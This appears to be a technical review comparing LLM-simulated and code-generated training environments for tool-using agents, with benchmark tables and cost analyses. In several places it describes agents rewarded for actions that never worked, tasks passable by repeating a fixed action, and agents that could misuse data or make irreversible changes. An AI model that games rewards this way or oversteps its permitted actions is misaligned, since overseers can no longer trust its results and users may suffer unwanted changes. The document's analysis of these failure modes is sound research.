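During reinforcement learning, o4-mini plays everything outside the agent. If the agent looks up an order, the exchange goes like this:

1. The training code builds a prompt from the shop's rules, the tool descriptions, one recorded conversation, everything that has happened so far and the agent's new call.
2. o4-mini checks the form of the call. If the call is malformed, it returns an error message and the agent can try again.
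3. If the call is well formed, o4-mini looks for the requested information in the recorded conversation and uses it if it is there.
4. Otherwise it invents a reply that fits the rules and the history.
5. The code adds the reply to the history, and the agent takes its next turn. When the agent writes to the customer instead of calling a tool, o4-mini writes the customer's answer.
6. At the end, o4-mini receives the rules and the whole history and returns a score of 1 or 0 with its reasons. Satisfying the customer isn't enough if the agent broke the shop's policy.

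The recorded conversation is a partial set of records, so the simulator's replies have some basis as long as the agent stays close to what the recording covers. If the agent looks up an order that isn't in the recording, the simulator invents a reply. For OfficeBench, a test of office tasks involving programs such as Word, Excel and email, the prompt also includes the task's own test data. This gives the simulator real records to work from, although the paper's abstract describes the method as needing none.

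Simia also produces trajectories for supervised fine-tuning. A model first discards faulty seed trajectories. GPT-5 or o4-mini then receives one seed and writes a complete new trajectory in a single call, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the replies. Ordinary code repairs broken formatting and removes trajectories that call nonexistent tools, but it does not check whether the invented replies agree with each other. Li and colleagues used this method to turn about 5,000 airline and shop trajectories into 90,000. They also turned 76 office tasks that each used one application into 30,000 trajectories aimed at tasks that use several applications.

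### What training on Simia achieved

The tests ran in the benchmarks' real environments. The τ²-bench scores below are averages over the airline and retail domains, and the OfficeBench scores cover tasks that use two or three applications.

| Model and test | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, τ²-bench | 36.9% | 58.9% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-bench | 23.8% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
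| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-bench | 14.7% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2% | 42.6% | 49.6% |

The 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o, which scored 54.2%, and came close to o4-mini's 63.2%. Most of the improvement came from imitation, and GPT-5 and o4-mini also wrote the agent's side of the recordings, so the smaller models may have learned mainly from how a stronger agent behaves and less from the simulated replies. A comparison between datasets of equal size is more informative about the replies. With 5,000 trajectories of each for τ²-bench, Qwen2.5-7B learned more from the simulated ones than from the seeds, which came from a real environment. On the other benchmarks, the two kinds were about equally useful.

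Reinforcement learning against the simulator added only 2 to 3 points on τ²-bench. It added 7 on OfficeBench, where the simulator had the task's data, though the two benchmarks also differ in many other ways. On OfficeBench tasks involving two applications, it also beat reinforcement learning in the real environment, 64.7% to 60.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 51 tasks, so the difference is probably two tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave more helpful error messages. In one case the real calendar returned only a fixed failure message, while the simulator, o4-mini, explained that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break, which was less faithful to the real tool but more useful for learning.

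The models may also have learned only narrow skills. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, compared Simia's released version of Qwen3-8B with the original. Simia's version did better on the airline tasks (38% against 24%) but worse on the shop tasks (35% against 43%). It also did worse on the telecoms tasks, which Simia had not covered (4% against 16%), and on multi-turn tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a general test of tool use (2% against 40%). The BFCL drop may partly reflect a mismatch between Simia's format for tool calls and the one the test required. The airline result is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the original model's 24% ran from 14% to 37%.

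### Why simulated state drifts

Without stored records, a simulator has to work out each fact from the conversation every time. Suppose a customer has $200 in store credit. The agent adds an $80 refund, exchanges a jacket for one that costs $35 more, and cancels a $60 order that the customer had paid for with credit, with dozens of unrelated calls in between. The balance is now $305, and a database would return that number. The simulating model has to find all three changes and add them up. If it misses the exchange, it returns $340. That becomes the most recent balance in the history, so later replies are likely to build on it.

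A longer history makes this worse because there are more replies that could be wrong, and each new reply has to be consistent with more earlier ones. Five replies make 10 pairs that could conflict, and fifty make 1,225. Even if each reply had a fixed and independent 2% chance of introducing a contradiction, 82% of rollouts with 10 replies would be free of contradictions, compared with only 13% of rollouts with 100 replies.

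### Rewards for changes that never happened

A simulator can also be consistent and wrong. Suppose the agent sends a refund call that the real shop would reject, and the simulating model confirms it. Every later lookup shows the refund, and the agent truthfully tells the customer what it saw. The grader sees a confirmed refund in the transcript and awards a 1, so GRPO makes the invalid call more likely in future. If the same model simulates the shop and grades the attempt, it will probably make the same mistake about the shop's rules both times, with no stored record to correct it.

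*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem by replaying actions. An agent attempted 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, and succeeded in 93%. It then attempted the same tasks in a simulation of the game run by a language model with ordinary prompting, and appeared to succeed in 97%. When the researchers repeated the agent's actions from the simulation in the real game, only 3% of the attempts succeeded.

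In one task, the agent had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table. It typed a command beginning with "put", which the game did not accept in that form. The real game would have replied that nothing happened, but the simulating model replied that the box was on the table. In the simulation, the agent then fetched the other box and put it down too, and the model reported success. In the replay on the real game, the agent was still holding the first box and could not pick up the second.

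The 3% is probably an extreme case, because one misunderstood command can ruin every task that ends with putting something down. On 40 tasks in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the agent succeeded in 37 simulated attempts but in only 18 replays. Even so, at least 19 of the 37 apparent successes were false. Training on them would have rewarded the agent for actions that don't work.

### A free model in every role

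To avoid paying for a commercial simulator like Simia's, Tang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a free model with 8 billion parameters that runs on their own processors. Their system, TRUSTEE, needs no recorded conversations. It picks up to ten tools from a library that contains only the names, descriptions and parameters of web services. Qwen3-8B writes a task for these tools, including the user's goal, the user's level of expertise, an opening message and the tools the agent should need. It then simulates the user and the tools while the agent attempts the task, and grades the attempt −1, 0 or 1.

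In one experiment the agent and the simulator were both Qwen3-8B, so the model was learning from a copy of itself. According to Tang and colleagues, this works because the simulator's prompt contains the user's real goal and the expected tools, while the agent sees only the conversation, which may start with a vague request. Checking an attempt against a known goal is also easier than finding a way to reach it. Hiding the goal, the user's description or the expected tools from the simulator reduced the trained agent's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 46.4% to between 43.0% and 44.4%.

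The curriculum uses a single number from 1 to 100 to keep tasks in the useful range of difficulty. After each batch, the system raises the number by 3 if the average reward was above 0.5 and lowers it by 3 if the average was below 0. Higher levels bring more tools, longer conversations, users with less expertise, vaguer requests, less detailed instructions for the agent and stricter grading. To keep the tasks varied, the system sometimes picks settings at random from those the current level allows. With the difficulty fixed at its highest level, training raised the multi-turn score only from 39.9% to 41.5%.

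The gains depended on how much training the agent already had. A version of Qwen3-8B that had not yet been trained as an assistant improved from 8% to 84% on one set of single-turn tasks, probably in large part by learning how to write a tool call, but from 0% to only 8% on multi-turn tasks. The finished Qwen3-8B improved on all six parts of the two benchmarks, though the 95% confidence intervals before and after training overlapped on every part. For example, it rose from 39.9% to 46.4% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and from 43.0% to 45.6% on τ²-bench's shop tasks.

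Training took 30 hours on eight processors, compared with 170 hours for EnvScaler, a system that generates tools as working code. One run needs roughly 100 million tokens from the simulator. At $15 per million, a commercial model would cost about $1,500 per run. A large lab could easily afford that, but these researchers could not afford to repeat it across many experiments. A bigger simulator may not help anyway. With a compressed version of a 397-billion-parameter model as the simulator, the trained Qwen3-8B reached only 41.3% on multi-turn tasks.

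To assess the simulation, Tang and colleagues had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rate 100 trajectories from 1 to 5. The simulated users scored 4.64 and the simulated tools 3.77. These ratings measure plausibility, since no real tools existed for comparison. In a separate test on 410 attempts, most with known answers, the grader classified 87% correctly, but 28% of the attempts it passed were wrong according to the reference labels. A manual check of a sample of 20 attempts that the labels marked incorrect found that 10 were right.

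TRUSTEE's rollouts are also too short to show much drift, since the agent gets at most six turns and three rounds of tool calls. Raising these limits to ten turns and five rounds lowered the multi-turn score to 44.3%. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to both the agent and the simulator becoming unreliable in longer exchanges.

### Rules, a trained simulator and a cache

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, cut the cost by using a language model only when simpler software can't answer. Their simulator, ToolEnv, covers 50,011 tools. Ordinary code first checks that the tool exists and that the call has the required parameters. It also adds occasional network failures and similar errors so that the agent learns to handle them. If the cache holds a reply to the same request, ToolEnv returns it. Otherwise a 14-billion-parameter model writes a reply, which ToolEnv caches.

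The researchers trained this model on 241,949 pairs of requests and replies selected from about 747,000. They call the pairs real-world data, but 10,000 of them came from Simia's dataset, where a language model had invented the replies.

Repeated calls take almost no computation because of the cache. It also removes some random variation from GRPO's comparisons, because two rollouts that make the same request get the same reply. But ToolEnv does not keep track of what the agent has changed. The 14-billion-parameter model's prompt contains the tool's documentation and the current request, but no history. If an agent looked up an order, refunded a charge and looked up the order again, the cache would return the first reply, still showing both charges. This does little harm for tools that only retrieve information, such as sports results or exchange rates, but it makes ToolEnv unsuitable for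 tasks like the refund.

Yue and colleagues assessed the value of training by measuring how often the agent succeeded with the benchmarks' own tools. On ToolBench, which has 765 tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 22% to 32% after it imitated demonstrations, and to 50% after reinforcement learning in ToolEnv. On API-Bank, the rate rose from 16% to 20% and then to 24%, but that test has only 50 tasks, so the last increase represents just two more tasks solved.

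The simulator accounts for only part of the large gain on ToolBench. The researchers also rewarded the agent for planning which calls to make together and which to make in order, and without that reward its score was 5 points lower. They did not compare ToolEnv's replies with those of real tools or train another agent on real tools, so the accuracy of the replies is unknown.

The grader was a separate, much larger model, Qwen3-235B. It judged whether the answer was complete, whether the tool replies supported the answer's claims, and whether those replies contained enough evidence for the task. On 100 trajectories, it agreed with human labels on these three questions 89%, 83% and 81% of the time, respectively. This kind of grading can catch an agent that claims a refund it never made, but it can't catch a refund that the simulator wrongly confirmed, because the grader treats the simulated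 replies as evidence.

### A simulator that keeps its own records

Long and colleagues propose Trace2Env, a system that gives the simulating model memory and tools to address inconsistency. They call this an agentic language world model, in which one agent acts as the environment for another. Trace2Env first builds a "worldbook" from recordings of a real system. The worldbook lists the possible actions, the facts that can change, examples of real replies, and rules that several recordings support. It then stays fixed, while the simulator keeps a separate record of the current state and a log of earlier actions and replies during each rollout.

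Before answering each action, the simulating model can look things up in all of these. It then proposes a reply and a list of changes to the state. Ordinary code tries the changes on a copy, checks them against the worldbook's rules, and saves them if they pass. In the store-credit example, each transaction would update one stored balance, which a later lookup could read directly.

This protection is incomplete because, in the version tested, the code still sends the reply to the agent when it rejects the changes. The agent could therefore read that a refund had gone through when the state record contained no refund.

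Even so, the replay results were much better. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 88% of simulated attempts and 85% of replays. When it typed the invalid "put" command, the simulator correctly replied that nothing had happened. The agent then checked what it was carrying, asked for help, found the right command and finished the task. On SciWorld, the replay success rate rose from 45% to 60%, still well below the 85% the agent achieved when it worked in the real environment.

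Long and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 score single simulated replies against the real ones, from 0 to 100, in seven other environments. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, Trace2Env raised the average score from 69.5 to 75.9. The score for replies imitating a command-line terminal rose from 55.8 to 65.4, but their factual accuracy was only 50.5. It is hard to predict the exact output of an arbitrary program without running it.

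These results don't establish how much the state record itself helps. Removing it lowered the terminal score by only about 1 point, with a standard error of 0.8, and the researchers did not repeat that experiment on longer interactions. In the tissue-box example, much of the benefit came from what the system had learned from recordings about which commands the game accepts.

The extra work raised the cost of a reply on terminal tasks to about $0.19, for five model calls in Trace2Env, compared with $0.04 for ordinary prompting. A training step with 1,024 rollouts of 50 tool calls each would cost about $9,600 instead of $2,000. Using a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reduced the cost to about $0.03 per terminal reply, or $1,500 per step, with a similar quality score. Long and colleagues did not train an agent in Trace2Env, so whether its greater fidelity leads to better training is still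 unknown.

### Tools without accessible code

The best reason to accept these weaknesses is that researchers cannot run the code behind many tools. A company may publish the documentation for its service but not the program or its data. Recordings of work in an internal business system may remain after access to the system has ended. ToolEnv has 50,011 tools, far too many to rebuild one by one. A simulator can start from a description, and Trace2Env built its worldbook for a simulated shop from only three recordings.

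Tang and colleagues also argue that many lessons don't require accurate replies. An agent learning to use a weather service has to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and read the answer correctly. It can learn all of this even if the reported weather is wrong. They cite ZeroSearch, which trained search agents on simulated results. A simulator with 7 billion parameters performed comparably to real search, and one with 14 billion could do better.

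The argument works well for tools that look things up but is much weaker for tools that change things, since an agent has to learn which actions the real system will accept and how those actions will change it. Tang and colleagues suggest using simulation for the first steps of training, or to replace specific tools that are unavailable or too expensive. For some tools, a model can write working code instead of simulating the responses, and Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Agent World Model*.

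## Agent World Model: generated services backed by databases

In Agent World Model (AWM), a language model writes a service once, as ordinary software. Agents then practise on that software, which produces its replies without a language model. Wang and colleagues, at the data company Snowflake and the University of North Carolina, used GPT-5 to write 1,000 such services. They published their prompts and parts of one service, a simplified copy of Spotify.

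### How the pipeline builds a service

The pipeline gives GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites as examples, and GPT-5 proposes more websites and apps, each with a description. Another model call rejects candidates that don't revolve around creating, reading, updating and deleting records. This keeps shops, booking systems and banks but excludes news sites and encyclopedias, because a model can invent a believable order but not a useful archive of articles. The pipeline also drops descriptions that closely resemble earlier ones and limits the number of services of each type so that online shops don't dominate the set. The final 1,000 include invented services such as ClinicPaws, a system for veterinary practices, and copies of real ones such as Gmail, Salesforce and Spotify, though the Spotify copy has only playlists and listening histories, not music.

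GPT-5 next writes ten tasks for each service. The service's software doesn't exist yet, and these tasks determine what it will have to do. An agent must be able to solve each task through tool calls, without clicking through pages. All tasks start with the user already logged in. One Spotify task is to find "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes".

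GPT-5 then designs a database with only the tables that the ten tasks need. The song task needs tables of users, artists, tracks and playlists, plus tables recording who made each track and which playlists contain it. The Spotify copy has 25 tables, stored in a single SQLite file, so the training system can give each rollout its own starting state by copying that file.

Empty tables would make the task impossible, so GPT-5 fills them with sample records. For the song task, the user must own a playlist with the right name, and the song must exist but not be in the playlist yet. Wang and colleagues also tell GPT-5 to include records that don't match a task's search, and extra records that an agent can safely delete.

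Before writing the program, GPT-5 specifies the name, purpose, inputs and outputs of each tool. In early trials, services with more than 30 tools often became inconsistent when the model wrote the code without this specification. The Spotify copy has 45 tools. Each is meant to do one small thing, such as searching for an artist or creating a playlist, so saving a song takes several calls. GPT-5 then writes the program, which for the Spotify copy is about 2,400 lines of Python and offers its tools through MCP.

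Each task also gets its own checking function, which compares the database before and after the rollout. For the song task, the function finds the playlist, lists its tracks in both versions and reports whether "Blinding Lights" is new. It also counts the tracks, which helps expose an agent that added the right song but removed another. The function examines only this playlist, so it would miss damage elsewhere in the account.

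GPT-5 reads the function's evidence together with the trajectory and chooses one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error. A completed task scores 1, a partially completed one 0.1, and either kind of error 0. A malformed tool call ends the rollout immediately with a score of −1. Without that penalty, more than 20% of calls were still malformed after 50 training steps.

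The pipeline runs the tables, records and program as GPT-5 produces them. If something crashes, another model call condenses the error message, and GPT-5 tries again, up to five times. About 87% to 88% of these components worked on the first attempt. The pipeline accepts a database even if up to 10% of the tables or records fail to load. This method finds crashes, but a tool that adds a song to the wrong playlist without causing an error would pass.

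### What it produced and what it cost

The 1,000 services contain 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. An average service has about 18 tables and nearly 2,000 lines of code. Wang and colleagues give the cost of GPT-5 at each stage:

| Stage | Cost per 100 samples |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | $0.43 |
| Tasks | $0.56 |
| Database design | $3.59 |
| Sample records | $13.75 |
| Tool specification | $23.74 |
| Program code | $12.81 |
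| Checking functions | $2.21 |
| Total | $57.09 |

The paper doesn't define "sample". If a sample is a complete service, each service cost about 57 cents and all 1,000 cost about $571. If it is a task, 100 samples cover only ten services, so each service cost $5.71 and the whole collection about $5,700. The table's rows may also count different things, since a service needs one program but ten checking functions. Even $5.71 is far less than the $20,000 that labs reportedly pay for a replica of a website, although a replica also includes pages to click on.

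### The training experiment

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, without giving them demonstrations first. To save computing power, they trained on 526 of the services, with 3,315 tasks. The two smaller models trained for up to 96 steps of 1,024 rollouts each, enough for each task to come up about twice. The largest model trained for only 32 steps.

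Agent World Model tested its models on three benchmarks that were not used to build the services: τ²-bench, BFCLv3 (the third version of the function-calling leaderboard) and MCP-Universe, which uses real MCP servers for tasks such as navigation, financial analysis and web search.

For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks and tools, but with GPT-5 generating every tool response. They also tested the 4B and 8B models that *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained on 191 generated environments. The table gives the percentage scores.

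| Test and model size | Original Qwen3 | GPT-5 simulator | EnvScaler | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | – | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | – | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe, 4B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
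| MCP-Universe, 8B | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe, 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 12.3 |

AWM came first on BFCLv3 and MCP-Universe at every size, but some of its leads were tiny. The MCP-Universe percentages fit a test of 179 tasks, so AWM's 4B model solved 12 tasks and the original model solved 11. At 8B the gain was larger, from 12 tasks to 20.

On τ²-bench, EnvScaler beat AWM by about six points at both sizes. Training in AWM also lowered the 8B model's score for declining to act when no tool fits, from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think the format rule caused the drop, because it always encourages the model to call a tool.

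### Working code against a simulator

AWM beat the GPT-5 simulator in all nine overall comparisons. Both used the same tasks and tools, so this is good evidence for using working code. Training on the simulator still raised the 14B model's BFCLv3 score by more than six points and the 8B model's τ²-bench score by almost five. On the telecoms part of τ²-bench, the 8B model scored 29.2 after training on the simulator and 23.5 after training on AWM. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

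Working code is also cheaper to run, because AWM calls GPT-5 only once per rollout, to give the verdict. These calls cost about $1.80 per training step, or about $173 over 96 steps.

A stored database helps make replies more consistent and scores more accurate, and either could explain the advantage. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with the verifier that helps separate these explanations. They trained the models in the same services with three kinds of scoring. In the first, a model judged the trajectory without evidence from the database. In the second, code alone decided pass or fail. The third was AWM's usual combination of code and a model judge.

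| Test and model size | Model only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4B | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, 14B | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

When a model was the only judge, training in working services was no better than training in the simulator. The simulator-trained models scored higher in four of these six cases, although they tied or scored lower on MCP-Universe. So a large part of AWM's advantage seems to come from the evidence the judge gets from the database, and less from consistent replies during the rollout.

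Two of Wang and colleagues' examples show why the combination works. In one, a tool failed when the agent tried to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. But the trajectory contained evidence that the task was done, so the judge accepted it, whereas a strict check for a database change would have failed it. In the other, a tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the duplicate. Every later call succeeded, so the trajectory looked fine, but the original event in the database was unchanged.

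The code-only version also gave no partial credit, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the judge's contribution. To test the judge's reliability, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 assess 100 trajectories five times each. Its five verdicts on completion agreed for 91% of the trajectories. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, and they do not report a comparison with human verdicts.

### EnvScaler, EnvFactory and a second test

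EnvScaler starts from existing collections of tasks and has a model infer what service each task implies. The model plans the service's records, rules and tools and writes them as a Python program. A testing model then makes 100 calls, some deliberately invalid, without seeing the code. After each call, a checking model reads the tool's code, its reply and the change in state, and decides whether the tool behaved correctly. EnvScaler discards environments that pass less than 85% of these tests. Unlike AWM's repair step, these checks can catch a tool that runs but does the wrong thing.

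The scoring also differs, in that a model breaks each task into conditions and writes a small function to test each one against the final state. The reward is the fraction of tests that pass. In a trial, rollouts took about 15 steps when the agent received the whole task at once, and over 25 when a simulated user revealed it gradually.

Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler did well on τ²-bench because its source tasks may overlap with that benchmark. A simpler explanation is that Song and colleagues first trained EnvScaler's models to imitate about 9,000 trajectories from a 30-billion-parameter teacher. Many of those trajectories were conversations with a simulated user, and τ²-bench is made up of conversations. AWM's models had no teacher and no practice at conversation.

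In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built far fewer environments than AWM, only 85, with 842 tools. A search agent looks for documentation of real services instead of inventing one from its name. A second agent writes the database and code, and a third tests whether the tools return the right results and change the records correctly. Generating one environment takes about 31,000 output tokens and three minutes.

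To write tasks, the system first works out which tools depend on others. Booking a hotel, for example, requires the hotel's internal number, which a customer would not know but a search tool returns. When the system picks the booking tool for a task, it also adds the search tool. It then writes a request that needs these tools, and rewrites it to sound more like a person by leaving out details the agent can work out and replacing exact names with phrases such as "the one from before". The reward is based on comparing the agent's tool calls with a reference list and comparing the final records. Weighting the two equally worked better than using either alone.

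Xu and colleagues also tested the released AWM and EnvScaler models themselves. These are their scores for the 8B models, including VitaBench, another test with simulated customers:

| Training | BFCLv3, single-turn | BFCLv3, multi-turn | τ²-bench | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3) | 84.3 | 41.3 | 32.3 | 16.7 |
| AWM | 84.8 | 42.3 | 28.4 | 16.5 |
| EnvScaler | 84.7 | 51.9 | 34.3 | 18.7 |
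| EnvFactory, reinforcement learning only | 84.4 | 44.4 | 29.1 | 17.0 |
| EnvFactory, demonstrations first | 86.0 | 49.0 | 33.7 | 18.7 |

AWM's large gains do not appear here. Averaged over these tests and MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of real MCP servers, its 8B model scored 28.7, slightly below the original model's 29.2. The 4B model improved slightly, from 24.1 to 25.5.

The main reason for the disagreement is that the original models did much better in Xu and colleagues' tests. AWM's 4B model scored about 22% on τ²-bench in both papers, but the original 4B model scored 16% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 25% in Xu and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues required every model to use the benchmarks through two general commands, one that lists the tools and one that calls them. AWM's models had practised with these commands, so part of their gain probably came from familiarity with the format. Familiarity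 may not explain the whole gain, because the simulator-trained models practised on the same tools and the two smaller ones gained little on BFCLv3. The papers also used different versions of some tests. Xu and colleagues were testing competitors of their own system, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

The table also suggests why EnvFactory and EnvScaler scored higher. Without demonstrations, EnvFactory's 8B model was within about two points of AWM's on every test, and the 4B results were similarly close. Most of EnvFactory's lead therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger model before reinforcement learning. But even without that step, EnvFactory roughly matched AWM with about a sixth as many environments.

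### Does the number of environments matter?

Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model on 10, 100 and 526 services. With 10, it performed much worse than the original model, probably because it overfitted to so few services. With 100 it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further.

Fewer services also meant fewer tasks. Ten services have at most 100 tasks, so at 64 tasks per step the model would train on almost all of them every two steps. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having fewer services from the effect of repeating the same tasks too often. Holding the number of tasks constant would have separated the two.

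Xu and colleagues found that scores also rose when they increased the number of environments from 50 to 75 and then to 85. They describe diminishing returns because the second increase helped less, but it added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

### Bugs in generated services

Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 services from each system for faults:

| | AWM, GPT-5.1 | AWM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | EnvScaler, GPT-5.1 | EnvScaler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
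|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services with a bug | 74% | 83% | 88% | 83% |
| Bugs per service | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Blocked tasks | 14.0% | 11.5% | 57.1% | 46.8% |

Many of the bugs affect only a few tools or unusual inputs, so they matter less than the share of blocked tasks, which are tasks an agent can't complete however well it works. AWM has a much smaller share of blocked tasks than EnvScaler. Yet EnvScaler's models did better in Xu and colleagues' tests, which suggests either that the inspecting models were too strict or that good demonstrations made up for many broken tasks.

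In a manual inspection of AWM's services, 44% of the bugs came from unhandled inputs, such as missing values or out-of-range numbers. Another 14% came from operations that broke the database's rules. The prompt for the program probably contributes to these bugs, since it forbids GPT-5 to write error handling or to check inputs beyond their type. These restrictions do keep the code short and make it more likely to run.

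About 4% of rollouts hit an environment error during training, not counting cases where a tool did the wrong thing without reporting an error. When an error makes a task impossible, usually every rollout fails and GRPO gets no training signal from the task. But if the judge mistakenly passes one rollout, the model is rewarded for a failed attempt.

The services still have bugs when a better model writes the code. When Wang and colleagues repeated the process with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 99% of the programs worked, but 89% of the services had bugs. With Qwen3.5, a model with freely available weights, 77% of the programs worked and every service had at least one bug.

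### Mostly short tasks

Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a median of six steps on AWM's tasks, with a limit of 20. About a third of the tasks need one to three tool calls, and 18% need 11 or more. Claude completed 31% of these longest tasks, compared with 63% to 72% of the tasks in each shorter group. The step limit may have caused some of the failures, because the longest tasks took nearly 18 steps on average.

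The benefit of training also shrank as tasks became harder. Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark tasks by the number of tool calls or actions they required:

| 8B model's gain over the original | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 26.7 points | 15.3 points | 1.1 points |
| τ²-bench | 9.3 points | 6.2 points | 4.5 points |

The researchers conclude that success on hard tasks depends more on abilities the model already has. The pattern also suggests that much of the BFCLv3 gain may have come from learning the format, which would help most on tasks that need only one or two correct calls. On τ²-bench, the gain was smaller on hard tasks than on simple ones, but still a fair proportion of the original 20.5%.

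The services leave out other parts of real work too. Each task stays within one service, and the agent always acts for the same logged-in user. It never has to check whether that user may see a record, and no other user changes the database while it works. Wang and colleagues warn that an overeager agent could misuse data or make changes it can't undo, and say developers should train agents in access control before deploying them.

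### Pipelines inside AI companies

DeepSeek had described a similar pipeline in December 2025, without releasing it or the environments. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an agent receives a type of task, such as planning a trip, along with a command line and a search tool. It collects data from the internet, stores it in a database and writes tools to use it. It then writes an easy task, a program that solves it and a function that checks the answer. The program may use only the tools, not the database directly, so a passing solution proves that an agent could do the task. The agent then makes the task harder in stages, adding tools as needed and updating the solution and the check each time.

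AWM has no such solution program, which may explain some of its blocked tasks. DeepSeek also discarded every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts. This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, about 5% of the agent tasks DeepSeek used. Most of the rest relied on real search engines and coding tools.

The published example asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels or restaurants, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a valid plan requires searching many combinations, but checking a plan is easy. Fourteen of the 15 tools look up information and the other submits the answer, so this task exercises planning rather than the ability to change records carefully.

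On a sample of 50 tasks, DeepSeek's earlier model succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time. DeepSeek then trained a model on only these generated tasks. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Universe and a third benchmark of tool use, while training only on search and coding brought no improvement on them. This is stronger evidence for the value of generated services than AWM's, because it comes from a much larger model and a direct comparison with other kinds of training. However, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

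By September 2026 DeepSeek was basing its environments on real use. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), employees and outside partners volunteer records of their work with the model. DeepSeek builds mock versions of the tools in those records, with the same input formats, replies and restrictions. It also turns reported failures into environments so that the model can practise the situations it handled badly. The company trains the model to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness, and rechecks each task whenever a new training run uses it.

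DeepSeek used standard training methods for this model and attributes essentially all the gains from this stage to better data and environments. The paper doesn't isolate how much of the improvement came from the mock tools rather than from more tasks and more computing power.

Other developers also start from existing tools or work. *IQuest-Q1* draws on public directories of web services and MCP servers. *Micius-Flash* (2026) builds environments from semiconductor work scenarios that experts have reviewed, and its developers tried the same method on game development. Such sources can supply requirements that a model would not guess from a service's name, but they depend on users, experts or documentation. AWM needs only a list of service names, and its code is public.

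## Agent-World and SPADE: environments fitted to the learner

Agent World Model writes all its services before training starts, so the tasks stay the same while the agent learns. Some become too easy, and others stay impossible. A training system can keep tasks in the useful difficulty band by choosing more carefully from the ones it has or by making new ones.

### Choosing from an existing pool

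*EnvSched* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) selects training tasks from existing environments instead of generating new ones. Its scheduler picks each batch from 2,550 EnvScaler tasks in 51 environments, prioritizing tasks whose rollout scores are likely to have high variance. With pass-or-fail scoring and success probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a 50% pass rate, 0.09 at 10%, and 0 when all rollouts pass or all fail.

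The scheduler predicts the variance from earlier rollouts of the task and of similar tasks, so it needs no trial runs. Similar tasks can come from different environments. For example, reassigning a consultant and moving a patient to another hospital bed both involve looking up a record, checking eligibility and replacing a link. Half of each batch goes to tasks with high predicted variance, and the other half to the environments and tasks the agent has practised least.

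With random selection, Qwen3-8B averaged 45.5% on three tool-use benchmarks after 200 training steps, up from 43.0% before training. With EnvSched it reached 48.8% after only 40 steps. Both runs used the same pool and the same number of rollouts per step, and the results average three repetitions, so this is unusually clean evidence that fitting tasks to the learner helps. (The scheduler also removes tasks that an agent can pass by repeating a fixed action, which may account for a little of the gain.)

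The next 160 steps raised the average only from 48.8% to 49.0%. The learning rate was falling during that time, but the model may also have learned most of what it could from the pool. A 30-billion-parameter model improved by another 1.6 points over the same steps. Once a model has learned all it can from a pool, better selection can't help, and somebody has to add tasks.

### How Agent-World builds its environments

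*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, generates new tasks in areas where the agent being trained is weak. It takes its themes from descriptions of real MCP servers in Smithery, a public directory, from documentation in existing tool-use datasets, and from companies' product requirement documents. An agent with a search engine, a browser and a command line then looks for real data on each theme, stores it as a database, and enlarges the database through further rounds of searching. ToolSpace, a later system, reuses this method. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, builds the databases and writes the tasks.

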